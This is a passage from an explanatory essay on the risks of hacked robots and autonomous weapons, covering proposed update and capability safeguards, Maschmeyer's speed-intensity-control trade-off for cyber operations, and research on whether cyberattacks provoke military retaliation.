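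Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots should accept updates only when plugged into an authorised charging station. This would stop an attacker from altering a robot by radio while it worked. But it wouldn't help if the maker's own update was malicious, and it could delay an urgent patch. Vermeer and colleagues worry particularly about Chinese makers supplying robots to the US, and the Chinese government might be able to order such a maker to sign a malicious update.

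They also propose limiting what robots can do. A hacked robot vacuum can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, so a buyer should have a reason for every extra capability. This protection works whoever the attacker is, but they acknowledge that the most useful robots are often those that could do the most damage.

### Why large attacks are hard to control

The best argument against these scenarios comes from Maschmeyer's own earlier work. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that cyber operations work like traditional spying and sabotage, because they secretly turn an enemy's systems against it. They therefore involve a trade-off between three things:

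- speed, meaning the time from starting an operation to producing its effect;
- intensity, meaning how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches;
- control over the target system and over what happens to it.

Improving the speed, intensity or control of a cyberattack usually makes the other two worse. An attacker who hurries has less time to learn how the target works and makes more mistakes. An attacker who reaches more machines is more likely to be caught, and the victim can then patch the flaw and remove the malware. Careful control takes time and usually means fewer targets. Stuxnet was intense and carefully controlled, but took about five years to develop.

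Maschmeyer tested the idea on five disruptive cyber operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine and found that the trade-off limited what they achieved. NotPetya, for example, did enormous damage, but the attackers had weak control over it. It spread far beyond Ukraine and even infected companies in Russia.

A simple calculation shows why secrecy is difficult on a large scale. Suppose that an attacker has altered some robots to act on a future date, and that each has a 0.1% chance a month of someone discovering the change. With 100 robots, the chance that nobody finds any of them within a month is about 90%. With 10,000, it is:

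0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.005%

After just one discovery, the maker could warn every owner. An attacker preparing RAND's port attack would have to hide changes in many types of robot and keep all of them working through updates and repairs.

But an attacker who has broken into a maker's update service doesn't need to alter any robots in advance. They have to hide one break-in rather than 10,000 altered robots, which weakens Maschmeyer's link between scale and discovery. Investigators found that someone had been slipping malicious code into updates of the Ukrainian accounting software for more than two months before NotPetya struck. Shared cloud services may also weaken the link. Operations are slow partly because attackers have to search for flaws, and AI tools can shorten that search.

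The political scientist Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's low estimate of what cyber operations can achieve ignores several important factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that the trade-off applies in every strategic setting, and that operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. An article in War on the Rocks accepts the trade-off but attributes US Cyber Command's slowness mostly to its structure. If that is right, better organisation could make some attacks faster without new technology.

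Maschmeyer first argued that subversion usually disappoints the attacker, and later that autonomous weapons are vulnerable to it. The two arguments are compatible, because if an attack could lose a battle, a general has to plan for it even though it will probably fail. Weapons also change the trade-off in one respect. They already carry explosives, so an attacker who controls even a few of them can do severe damage without having to reach thousands of machines.

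Because an exploit loses value once it is used, a government with one good exploit for an enemy's weapons has a reason to save it for a war, which makes attacks rarer in peacetime. But if the government learns that the enemy is about to patch the flaw, it may have to use the exploit or lose it. In a crisis, that could encourage an early attack.

### Whether cyberattacks provoke force

So far, cyberattacks have seldom led to military retaliation. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011 and found that only 20 had used cyberattacks against each other, mostly on a small scale. In a 2019 paper, Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared cyberattacks with fighting in the wars in Ukraine and Syria and found little sign that the cyberattacks had changed what happened on the battlefield.

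Individual cases mostly fit this pattern. Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with open military force, although US officials later blamed Iranian hackers for attacks on American banks. According to the Cato Institute, US cyber operations against North Korea's missile programme failed to stop it but avoided escalation. One exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire that weekend, so the hacking didn't start the fighting.

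In survey experiments, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that had similar effects but used different means. People were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional or nuclear attack.

Ryan Shandler and colleagues later showed invented television news reports of terrorist attacks to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Among the cyberattacks, only those that killed people produced strong support for military retaliation, and anger explained the effect better than fear did.

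The two experiments have somewhat different implications for robots. Kreps and Schneider's suggests that people would be more restrained if they learned that hacking had caused the harm, even if it was serious. Shandler and colleagues' suggests that deaths would remove much of that restraint. Both measured what members of the public said about imaginary attacks, and governments may respond differently because they have more information and more to lose.

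States usually choose cyberattacks because they expect them not to start a war, so the historical record is also biased by the attackers' caution. Someone who hacked a weapon to set off a flash conflict would choose a target and a moment likely to start one.

### If hacked robots killed people

Nearly all of this evidence comes from attacks that damaged data or equipment or caused financial losses. A hacked robot that killed people in public would be much more like a conventional attack. Witnesses would see a machine strike someone, and they might not learn that it had been hacked until days later, after they had formed an opinion about who should be punished.

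Attacks that damage only robots may provoke less force than people expect. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes in response, then called them off. He said they would have killed about 150 people, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". The United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers instead. A government whose robots were hacked and disabled, with nobody hurt, could make a similar choice.

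The number of deaths, the victim's confidence about who was responsible and the state of relations beforehand would probably all affect escalation more than the use of a robot as the weapon. A hacked delivery robot that injured one person would most likely lead to a police investigation. If hacked military drones killed dozens of soldiers on a tense border, past restraint after cyberattacks would be a poor guide to what happened next.
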